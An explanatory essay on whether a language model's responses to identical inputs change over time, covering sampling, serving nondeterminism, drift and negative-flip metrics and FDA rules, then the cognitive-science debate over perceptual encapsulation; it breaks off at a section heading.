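# Whether a trained AI model's responses to the same inputs change during further training or deployment

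## What a model's input-output mapping is and what can change it

A trained language model is a function that takes in text (and, in many systems, images) and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. The numbers that define this function stay the same from one conversation to the next unless the developer trains the model further. Yet people who use chatbots often get a different answer when they repeat a question a week later, and developers who train a model further on one task sometimes find that its answers on unrelated subjects have changed. These observations raise questions for machine learning about whether and how much a trained model's responses to the same inputs change, and how anyone could tell. Cognitive scientists have argued for decades over a similar question, whether what people believe can alter what they see. In both fields, it helps to distinguish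 the information a system can use while producing an answer from the things that can change the system itself over time.

### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Its running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". After this phrase, a model with a vocabulary of only four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary can hold more than a hundred thousand of them. To produce a longer text, software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all" is added, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

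Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the general rule, which in slightly different notation is

p(y | x; θ) = p(y₁ | x; θ) × p(y₂ | x, y₁; θ) × … × p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁; θ)

Here x is the input, a sequence of tokens, y is a possible output of m tokens, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. For a given θ, the formula assigns a probability to every y for every x. This assignment is the model's input-output mapping.

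Developers set θ in stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and train the network to predict each next token in a body of text, which for Llama 3 was more than 15 trillion tokens. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all" and the model gave it a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82; at 0.9, it would be about 0.11. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are instructions paired with good responses, and only the response tokens count towards the penalty.

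Reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more likely. Developers can fit a reward function r(x, y) to people's comparisons of pairs of responses. In mathematics and similar fields, where software can check an answer, the reward can depend directly on correctness. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. Zeng and colleagues derive that, under this penalty, the ideal new probability of y is proportional to the old one multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If two responses start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher, then with β at 0.5 it becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this because it adjusts a single θ shared by all inputs.

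After the last stage the developer normally freezes θ. To generate text, the network produces a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Before this step, the software divides the scores by a setting called temperature, τ. For the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin give "all" a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Many services first cut off the least likely tokens; Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a cut-off at 0.99 or 0.999 of the total probability. By convention, a temperature of 0 means that the software always takes the most likely token, which is called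 greedy decoding.

Random drawing makes responses vary a good deal even when the function stays the same. Two independent draws from the four-word distribution agree about one time in three at τ = 1 (0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08² ≈ 0.33) and nine times in ten at τ = 0.1.

### What the context contains

The context is everything the model receives for one answer, and the user's question is often the smallest part of it. The system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that the user does not normally see, comes before the question. Jurafsky and Martin note that the one for Claude, Anthropic's model, runs to thousands of tokens. Earlier turns of the conversation follow, and sometimes files or search results. All of this belongs to x, so any of it can change the answer while θ stays the same. A few worked examples in a prompt can even get a model to perform a task it otherwise does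 badly. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and note that it changes no weights and that when the conversation ends, "whatever was learned has vanished".

A chatbot with stored memory carries information from one conversation to another. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones", much as custom instructions are. On that description, memory is part of x and does not change θ. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar feature that carries context into new conversations.

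The store can also change without any action by the user. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that rewrites memories as time passes, so that after July, an entry about a planned July trip to Singapore becomes a record of a past trip. The same words may therefore produce a different x a month later, even if the user has not opened the app in between. The same announcement gives an example of how much memory can change an answer. Asked what to buy for automatic flash metering in underwater photography, ChatGPT gave a general checklist without memory, but with memory it recommended a particular trigger to fit the user's camera and housing. OpenAI chose this example to advertise the feature, so the typical effect cannot be inferred from it.

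Conversations can eventually affect the weights through further training. OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models if the account's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. The effects of this training appear in a later θ, for all users at once.

### Three things people call "the model"

The mapping defined by the weights alone is the function p(y | x; θ), the probability of output y given input x and weights θ, computed in exact arithmetic. Two inputs are the same if they consist of the same sequence of tokens, which a change in spacing or capitalization can alter. The time of day, the machine and the user's identity affect the function's result only if they appear in x.

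In practice, nobody runs that function exactly. Programmers who use an API, the interface by which other software sends text to a model, reach a served model, which is the weights together with the software, hardware, numerical precision and settings that run them. Computers round their sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post from Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. On a shared server, the order of addition can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests the machine processes together, and therefore on how many other people are using it.

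To test how much this matters, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, although in the textbook account greedy decoding with an identical context and model always yields the same string. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Because each new token joins the context, a small difference like this can change the rest of the text. When the lab substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, so the variation had come from how the model was served, not from any change in its weights.

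Numerical format has a similar effect. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same model and prompt with greedy decoding on identical hardware and got different outputs in BF16 and FP16, two 16-bit number formats. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs also differ with the type and number of graphics processors, and recommends 32-bit numbers for reproducible results. Outputs tend to diverge where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Du and colleagues therefore recomputed the network's last step in 32 bits only when the margin was small, which raised exact agreement by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor, though the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight or more. A fair comparison of a served model on two dates thus needs the same complete token sequence,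 settings, number format, software, hardware and, strictly, batch size.

A chat product assembles x from the user's question, the system prompt, the memory store, the earlier turns and whatever a search or a connected app returns. Two questions count as the same input only if all of these match, often including the date. Users control some of this. ChatGPT's temporary chats, for instance, have an "Unpersonalized" option that leaves out memories and custom instructions. Users cannot change the system prompt, but the company can. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically updates the prompt in its apps and that these updates do not apply to the API. For current models, it publishes only the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off. The difference between the product and the served model matters in practice. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality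 reports*, Anthropic traced complaints about its programming tool to changes that did not affect the API.

### The same question on Monday and on Friday

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT on Monday, "What should I have for lunch?", and the answer is lentil soup. On Friday the user types the same words into a new chat, and the answer is pad thai. At least five things could explain the difference.

| What was different on Friday | Weights alone | Served model | Product |
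|---|---|---|---|
| Another random draw | same | same | same |
| A stored memory that the user likes Thai food | same | same | changed |
| A new line in the system prompt | same | same | changed |
| A different numerical format | same | changed | changed |
| New weights | changed | changed | changed |

The random draw alone is often enough to explain a different answer. If soup had a 40 per cent chance and pad thai a 30 per cent chance on both days, nothing has changed except the draw. The effect of memory can be described as a change in how the product maps the typed question to answers, or as a change in the input, if memory is counted as part of the input. Either description works if it is used consistently.

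Numerical format is similarly hard to classify. Storing the weights in a coarser format is simpler to count as serving than as a new θ, even though it rounds the weights, because the trained θ still exists and the provider could go back to it. Server load also belongs in that row. Traffic may vary with the time of day, and the typical batch size with it, so in principle the served model's answers could shift a little even though no engineer has changed anything.

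When people complain that a model has changed, they usually have new weights in mind, but users may not be told when the weights change. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that providers may put a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) or a fine-tuned variant behind an unchanged model name. Distinguishing new weights from other causes of a different answer takes many answers from each date being compared and some idea of how much an unchanged model's answers vary.

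### Frozen weights cannot drift

The formula p(y | x; θ) does not include the date as a variable. A function returns one value for each set of arguments, so if θ and x are fixed, the distribution over answers is the same on Friday as on Monday. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that any actual service is stable, but it does narrow the possible causes of drift. Drift is a change over time in the output distribution for a fixed complete input, beyond what repeated sampling produces. If someone demonstrates drift in this sense, either the weights or something in how the model is served has changed. If they held only the typed question fixed, the way the product assembles x may also have changed.

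How easily someone can check whether a model's mapping has changed depends on their access to the model. A researcher who has downloaded it has both θ and x on disk and can make its answers repeatable, although it then runs more slowly. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's speed tests, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. Customers of a closed service have no copy of θ, and in a chat app they don't see all of x either, so they have to infer a change from the answers. Some systems also keep training while people use them, so their θ changes over time and the question is how much of the old mapping survives each update.

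## What counts as drift and how it is measured

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the served model gave output y to the complete input x on an earlier date, and q(y | x) the probability on a later date. The model has drifted on x if p and q differ. Someone who suspects drift usually can't see these probabilities and has only some answers from each date. Comparing one answer from each date doesn't establish whether the model has drifted, even if the two answers are identical.

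### Distances between two distributions

The simplest measure for a single prompt is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outputs y:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y | x) − q(y | x)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no output in common. For example, a model might refuse a certain request with probability 0.9 before an update and 0.6 after it. If refusing and complying are the only outcomes of interest, the probability of refusing has fallen by 0.3 and the probability of complying has risen by 0.3, so the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The distance is also the most that the probability of any kind of answer can have changed.

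Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y | x) × ln(p(y | x) / q(y | x))

In the refusal example, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. With p and q swapped it is 0.31, so a KL figure means little without its direction. The divergence is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that has nonzero probability under p. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compute both directions and also the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related symmetric measure that compares p and q with their average. In the refusal example it is 0.06, and its maximum is ln 2, or 0.69.

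The choice of measure matters most for rare outputs. If the probability of a dangerous answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the total variation distance is about 0.001. The distance is about the same if the probability of a common answer rises from 50 to 50.1 per cent. KL(q ‖ p), however, is about 0.006 in the first case and 0.000002 in the second, a roughly 3,000-fold difference. Total variation is therefore better for estimating how many users might notice a change, but poor for detecting whether something rare and serious has become much more likely.

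A response of several hundred tokens has too many possible texts to sum over. But the KL divergence between whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each next token, averaged over texts drawn from p, so people who hold both sets of weights can estimate it. They feed a text written by one version to both versions token by token and compare the probabilities at each step. Sheng and Lu approximate this by keeping only the 50 most likely tokens, which hold more than 99.9 per cent of the probability on average. The method works only if both versions number their tokens the same way, which Llama 2 and Llama 3, for example, do not.

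Customers of a closed service generally can't do any of this. They have to collect answers, sort them into categories and count them, as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did when they compared versions of GPT-4 in 2023. Sorting discards information, because two versions may refuse equally often but in quite different words. The distance between category frequencies is therefore a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions of answers.

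### How often an unchanged model disagrees with itself

In the refusal example, two independent answers from the old model disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even without drift. An answer from the old model and one from the new model disagree 42 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6). Attributing all 42 points to the update would therefore overstate its effect.

The baseline should account for noise in both models, so it is the average of their self-disagreement rates. Two answers from the old model disagree 18 per cent of the time, and two from the noisier new model disagree 48 per cent of the time, which gives a baseline of 33 per cent. The old and new models disagree with each other 42 per cent of the time. The excess over the baseline is 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 distance, and this relation always holds with two categories. Disagreement rates therefore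 make small drifts look tiny, since a shift of 0.1 in the refusal rate adds only one percentage point to the baseline.

A null test measures how much apparent drift is noise by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model, using the same prompts and statistic as the real comparison. Its result depends heavily on sample size. If a model refuses with a constant probability of 0.9, the refusal rates in two batches of ten answers will differ by 30 percentage points or more about 6 per cent of the time. With 100 answers per batch, a gap that large almost never happens.

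In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran many such repeats on gpt-4o-mini, through OpenAI's API, and llama3.1-8b, on a local machine. She divided the number of distinct answers by the number of runs. With 20 or 30 runs per prompt, a perfectly repeatable model would score between 0.03 and 0.05. At temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini scored 0.24, or roughly five to seven different answers per prompt, and llama3.1-8b scored 0.09, or roughly two or three. At temperature 0.7, both scored 0.99, so a test that counted exact text matches would find "drift" on nearly every prompt, even without an update. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it is the noise that a change in the model has to exceed. Her measures compare only words, so they count harmless paraphrases as differences.

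### From churn to negative flips

Researchers first studied changes between versions in classifiers, which give each input one label without random sampling. In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016) defined churn as the expected percentage of inputs on which two classifiers predict different classes. They pointed out that a rise in accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent can come with very different amounts of churn. If the new classifier corrects mistakes on 1 per cent of inputs and changes nothing else, churn is 1 per cent. If it corrects all the old mistakes, on 10 per cent of inputs, but makes new ones on another 9 per cent, churn is 19 per cent.

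Cormier and colleagues were concerned about churn partly because it makes it harder to show statistically that a new classifier is better. In the low-churn case, a developer has to label only ten disagreements between the old and new classifiers to show this, compared with almost 1,000 in the high-churn case. Counting the disagreements requires no labels, so developers can do it on a very large sample of ordinary inputs. To reduce churn, the researchers trained the new classifier towards a mixture of the true label and the old classifier's prediction wherever the old classifier was right.

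The same arithmetic applies to a language model that takes a test of 1,000 questions before and after an update and improves from 800 right answers to 820:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Old version wrong** | 80 | 120 |

The net gain of 20 comes from 140 changed verdicts, of which 80 are positive flips, where the new version corrects a mistake, and 60 are negative flips, where it makes a new one. On the one-sided test that Cormier and colleagues use, 80 positive flips out of 140 are just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the update had corrected 20 mistakes and introduced none, the evidence of improvement would have been overwhelming. Churn may also be higher than 14 per cent, because the new version may have given a different wrong answer to some of the 120 questions that both versions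 got wrong. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) treats changes from one wrong answer to another as benign, which is one reason later work has concentrated on negative flips.

Some churn arises even when a developer intends no change. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes training the same network twice on advertising data and measuring the average difference between the two sets of predictions. Two genuinely different versions should differ by at least that much. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report that two copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-152, which differed only in their random starting weights, both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy but disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the images. Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Churn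 with the Set of Good Models*, analyse churn in terms of the many models that fit the data almost equally well, any of which might replace the current one.

This retraining floor serves a different purpose from a null test on frozen weights. It shows whether a new version differs from the old one by more than a retrained copy of the old one would. If a provider retrained its model on the same data and deployed the result, the developers might see only ordinary churn, but the mapping from inputs to responses that customers use would have drifted.

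Yan and colleagues also showed that improving accuracy does not eliminate negative flips. When they replaced AlexNet with the much stronger ResNet-152, negative flips still made up 3 per cent of all test images. Their remedy, focal distillation, penalizes the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one got right. In a test with two training runs of one small network, it cut negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent of images and raised the error rate only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent.

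Published negative flip rates are not always comparable, because papers use different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, which gives 60/1,000, or 6 per cent, in the 1,000-question example. Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right, which gives 60/800, or 7.5 per cent.

Sheng and Lu write that Xie and colleagues brought the idea to language processing in 2021. Their own study covers six updates to openly available models, including Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the test counts as correct, but the generally stronger Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The study also used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. In the five main comparisons, the old versions solved between 43 and 125 of them, and each new version failed 10 to 17 problems that its predecessor had solved.

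Sheng and Lu tested whether flips fall on questions where the old model was unsure. They measured how often it was less confident on a flipped question than on an unflipped one, where 0.5 is chance. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the figure was between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five main updates. On HumanEval it was between 0.44 and 0.64, so the old model's confidence was a poor predictor of which programs the new one would get wrong.

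Their flips come from a single greedy answer per version, which is repeatable but crude. A tiny change in two nearly tied probabilities can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a large change that leaves the same token on top produces no flip. Sampled answers can differ even when the model hasn't changed. A model that gets each question right with probability 0.9 will lose about 9 per cent of questions between two runs and gain about another 9 per cent. Cacioli (2026), whose method Sheng and Lu describe, samples each item repeatedly and looks for changes larger than that noise, which seems the sounder approach when there is enough compute for it.

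### Changes in the world and in the input

In much of machine learning, "drift" refers to changes in the world. Data drift is a change in the inputs people send. Concept drift, as Nicholson defines it, is a change in the relationship between inputs and the correct outputs. Either can make a system perform worse even if the model's p(y | x) does not change.

As an example of data drift, a model might answer 95 per cent of easy questions correctly and 60 per cent of hard ones. If the share of hard questions rises from 20 to 50 per cent, its overall accuracy falls from 88 to 77.5 per cent. As an example of concept drift, a frozen model without web access might be asked who holds the marathon world record. After someone else breaks the record, the model still gives the same name with the same probability, and only the correct answer has changed. A tester who updated the answer key between two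 runs would record a negative flip on that question even if the model's output was identical.

Rerunning a stored set of inputs and comparing the outputs themselves, rather than their accuracy, separates drift in the model's mapping from inputs to outputs from both of these. The stored set is less useful for estimating how well the system now serves its users because, as Cormier and colleagues noted, a fixed test set gradually stops resembling what people send.

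Earlier turns of a conversation are part of the input x, so a chatbot that declines a request in its first reply and agrees in its twentieth has not necessarily drifted. Testing for drift would mean replaying the whole conversation up to the twentieth reply on both dates. The replay has to be exact, because small changes in wording can change the answers. When Nicholson replaced some words of her prompts with synonyms, the share of distinct answers from gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0 rose from 0.24 to 0.57.

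A product can also produce negative flips while its language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines systems that look up documents before answering and measures which queries get worse results when developers replace only the component that finds the documents. The product regresses on those queries because the language model receives different input.

### Why other people's requests can alter an answer

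Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers from one frozen model at temperature 0 because of how the model was served. In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the lab attributes the variation mainly to changes in batch size. If the server processed exactly the same batch twice, it would normally get exactly the same numbers. Many engineers had blamed such variation on the parallel threads in a graphics processor, which can finish, and so add numbers, in an unpredictable order. The lab found that a typical run of a language model contains almost no sums whose order depends on when threads finish.

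Batch size matters because it affects how the processor divides its work. Each layer of a network computes long sums of products. A large batch provides enough separate sums to keep the whole processor busy, so each sum can be computed from the first term to the last. With a small batch, the software often splits each sum into parts, computes the parts in parallel and then adds the subtotals. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as common at low batch sizes.

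Rounding can make the two procedures give different totals. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each step gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds in two halves, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100 and 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, so the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, so their rounding errors are much smaller, but these errors pass through many layers and can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

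Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them in traffic of six requests per second and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. Typically hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some answers matched completely. But after the first difference, most pairs of answers diverged again almost at once. If two almost equally likely tokens swapped rank, a measure that counts mismatched tokens would therefore record hundreds of apparent changes. Scoring a fixed text under both conditions avoids this.

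Differences in hardware and batch size can change benchmark scores. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a finding by Yuan and colleagues (2025) that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, even with greedy decoding and the same 16-bit format. That is about the size of the nine-point average gain from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 in Sheng and Lu's study, though on a different test. A single score from each of two dates is therefore weak evidence that the weights changed if the hardware was not recorded.

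Engineers can remove the batch effect, but with some loss of speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building Thinking Machines Lab's approach into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In tests of 50 trials each, the ordinary version produced as many as 18 different outputs from the same input. The repeatable version always produced one, with an average slowdown of 34 per cent. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of eleven required repeatability, SGLang slowed the whole batch from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates text at full speed, rechecks recent tokens in groups of a fixed size and redoes any that don't match. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding every batch to the same size.

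Routines that give the same result at every batch size may still give different results on different types of processor. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduling and caching software must also behave consistently, since correct arithmetic cannot make up for a different input. Hardware or software differences like these may explain why Nicholson's local model varied even with a batch size of one and fixed random seeds, though she does not identify the cause.

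Ordinary variation in batch size is noise, and the null test should include it. A tester who draws both null samples in the same quiet hour will probably underestimate this noise, so the samples should cover the same range of times and loads as the main comparison. But a lasting move to different processors can permanently shift the served model's distribution, and that shift counts as drift even though the weights are the same.

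### "Locked" algorithms and planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, distinguishes locked from adaptive algorithms. The paper defines a locked algorithm as one that gives "the same result each time" it receives a given input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same input may give different outputs before and after an update. Most of the AI medical devices that the agency had authorized by then were locked.

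A language model with frozen weights that samples its answers meets only one of the two conditions in the definition of "locked", because it doesn't change with use but doesn't always give the same result for the same input. It isn't adaptive either, because it doesn't learn from one answer to the next. The FDA's examples of locked algorithms were look-up tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, which normally meet both conditions. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter for regulatory specialists, says only that locked AI "generally" gives the same result, and makes an exception for non-deterministic algorithms.

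Setting the temperature to 0 does not fully solve the problem, for the reasons that Thinking Machines Lab found. A developer could also make the random draw repeatable. SGLang's repeatable mode computes its random noise from a number called a seed, so the same input and seed always give the same answer, even at temperatures above 0. The model then fits the FDA's wording if the seed counts as part of the input, but a patient who gets a new seed with each question will still see varying answers. Reading "result" as the distribution over answers makes more sense. On that reading, a model with frozen weights and a fixed serving setup is locked, and a null test can check this.

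Device manufacturers can now seek FDA authorization for planned changes in advance. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025 version) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan with the device's application, and if it authorizes the device, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. A company could thus plan to retrain a device that reads mammograms if it set out beforehand how it would test each new version. Negative flips would be an obvious measure in such a test, since average accuracy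 can rise while the device starts to miss tumours it used to find.

Generative models are harder to fit into this scheme. In August 2026 the FDA requested comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use them. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists ways the paper says these devices could change over time, including new underlying models, prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails. The paper sets no requirements, but according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it raises the possibility that monitoring after release may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. A manufacturer that builds on another company's model would then need to detect drift it did not cause, often with access only to that model's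 answers.

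## Cognitive impenetrability and encapsulation in human perception

Much of the debate over whether people's beliefs can alter what they see concerns a figure that the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It consists of two horizontal lines of equal length, one with arrowheads whose fins fold back over the line and the other with fins that spread outwards from its ends. Most people see the line with the spreading fins as longer, and it still looks longer to them after they have measured both lines and accepted that they are equal.

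In the mid-twentieth century, many psychologists thought that beliefs and desires affect how things look. Pylyshyn (1999) reports in *Is vision continuous with cognition?* that a 1947 paper by Jerome Bruner inspired about 300 experiments over the next ten years. In these experiments, hungry people saw food more readily, poor children overestimated the size of coins compared with richer children, and people needed a longer look to recognize a black ace of hearts than a normal playing card. Philosophers of science, including Thomas Kuhn, cited such results to argue that scientists' theories affect their observations. If they were right, two scientists with rival theories might look at the same instrument and see different things, which would make it hard for any observation to settle their dispute.

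### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the opposing view in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He accepted that seeing involves inference, because the light that reaches the eye fits many possible scenes. A line on the retina might come from a short line nearby or a longer one further away. To choose between them, the visual system needs background information, and in principle it could use everything the person believes. Fodor proposed that perception instead consists of specialized modules, each of which can use only a small store of information reserved for its own task. Clarke (2020) calls this store a proprietary database in *Cognitive penetration and informational encapsulation*, citing Fodor's 1985 précis of the book. The database of a module that works out shape from shading might include the assumption that light comes from above, but not the person's beliefs about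 the weather.

A system is informationally encapsulated if, while it computes, it lacks access to most of the information in the rest of the mind. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, list eight other features that Fodor attributed to modules. For example, modules work fast, and they work automatically, so people can't choose to hear speech in their own language as noise. Fodor considered encapsulation the essential feature. It helps explain the speed, since a system with little information to search can finish quickly. He thought that reasoning, by contrast, can draw on almost anything a person knows. A detective investigating a burglary might use her knowledge of train times or the habits of dogs.

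The Müller-Lyer illusion was Fodor's favourite evidence. If the module that estimates length could use the belief that the lines are equal, it should correct the error, because the belief is true, relevant and easy to confirm. The lines still look unequal, so the module presumably cannot use the belief. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) quotes a 1984 paper in which Fodor asked, "Why isn't perception penetrated by THAT piece of background theory?" Other illusions also persist when the viewer knows the truth. Pylyshyn mentions the Ames room, where a person on one side looks much bigger than a person on the other, even to someone who built the room.

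The argument has a gap, because a visual system with access to the belief might give it so little weight, compared with the evidence from the eyes, that the illusion would persist. But anyone who prefers this explanation has to say why even complete certainty about the lengths makes no visible difference.

### Pylyshyn's definition and early vision

Pylyshyn calls a system cognitively penetrable if beliefs and goals can change the function it computes in a way that bears some logical relation to their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable in this sense, because someone who learns that an answer is a bird will try the names of birds. The influence does not have to be strictly logical, and Pylyshyn counts rules of thumb and even guesses. He avoids the word "module" because people use it for several separate ideas.

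Pylyshyn accepts that vision as a whole is penetrable by this standard, but argues that early vision, which turns patterns of light into a description of the three-dimensional surfaces of objects, is not. He defines early vision by its function because its precise location in the brain is unknown. He argues that beliefs can influence seeing only before early vision starts, by directing attention to a particular place or property, and after it finishes, by helping people identify what is there. For example, someone may use anything he knows about Ms Jones's habits and whereabouts to recognize her, but only after early vision has determined the shape of her face.

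As early vision builds up a scene from small details, its interpretation of one part of an image can affect its interpretation of another. Psychologists often call such influences "top-down", but Pylyshyn does not count them as cognitive penetration, because they begin and end within vision.

Pylyshyn restricts his claim to early vision, which makes it easier to defend but harder to test. The poor children in the coin experiment, for example, may have seen the coins as larger than they were, or seen them correctly and then misjudged their size. An experiment counts against his claim only if it controls what people attend to and separates what they see from how they judge it.

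Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl defended a similar position in 2016. According to Clarke, they deny that cognitive penetration occurs and argue that if it did, researchers would have to take people's beliefs, desires and expectations into account whenever they studied perception. They exclude cases in which a belief leads someone to move her head, because that changes the light reaching her eyes. Clarke adds that a belief can affect vision without changing that light and still not penetrate it. A student convinced that she will fail an exam may get a migraine and see flashing lights, but flashing lights have no logical connection with exams. Cognitive penetration would occur if someone's belief that hearts are usually red made an orange heart shape look redder.

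A laboratory at Yale lists 182 studies published since 1995 that claim to have found effects of cognition on perception. This number is weaker evidence for cognitive penetration if attention or judgement could explain many of the results in the same way. Still, anyone who denies cognitive penetration has many experiments to explain.

### Why penetration and encapsulation can occur together

Clarke argues that evidence for cognitive penetration need not be evidence against encapsulation, though both sides in this debate usually assume it is. Fodor thought vision contained many small modules rather than one big one, and that some of them could take their input from others.

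Suppose one module finds the dots in a picture and passes their positions to another, which groups dots into shapes by fixed rules. The picture has dots at three corners of a square. The viewer deliberately imagines a dot at the fourth corner, this dot is passed to the grouping module with the other three, and the module outputs a square. What the viewer sees has changed in a way that makes sense given her intention, so her vision is cognitively penetrable. But the grouping module is still encapsulated, because it has used only its input and its fixed rules and has no access to her intention or anything else she knows. The example relies on Clarke's distinction between a module's input, which changes all the time, and its database, which stays fixed.

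Clarke thinks mental imagery may work this way. He describes an experiment by Brockmole and colleagues (2002) in which people saw 24 dots on a 5 × 5 grid, in two sets of 12, and had to find the empty place. They did well if the second set appeared within 50 milliseconds of the first, because the visual system merged the two, but badly if the gap was 100 milliseconds. But when the researchers told people to imagine the first set still there and waited at least 1.5 seconds before showing the second, about the time it takes to form a mental image, people did almost as well as if all the dots had appeared together.

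Clarke admits that people might have used thought rather than vision to combine the image with what they saw. He finds stronger support in a study by Pearson and colleagues (2008), who showed each eye a different pattern, which makes people see one pattern for a while and then the other. Imagining one of the patterns beforehand made it more likely to dominate, much as a faint glimpse of it would have. This suggests that imagined patterns affect the same visual mechanisms as real ones, but it doesn't show that those mechanisms are Fodor's modules.

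If Clarke is right, Fodor can keep his modules, but their encapsulation may not achieve everything he wanted. Fodor hoped it would let scientists with rival theories make the same observations. If their thoughts can alter what passes between modules, their observations might still differ. Clarke concedes that this is the hardest case for his proposal.

Encapsulation is also relative to a source of information. A visual module that could use sounds but not beliefs would be cognitively impenetrable, but not encapsulated from hearing. Encapsulation concerns what a module can use while it computes, so a module can be encapsulated whether or not years of experience could change its database.

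### Churchland and Fodor on training

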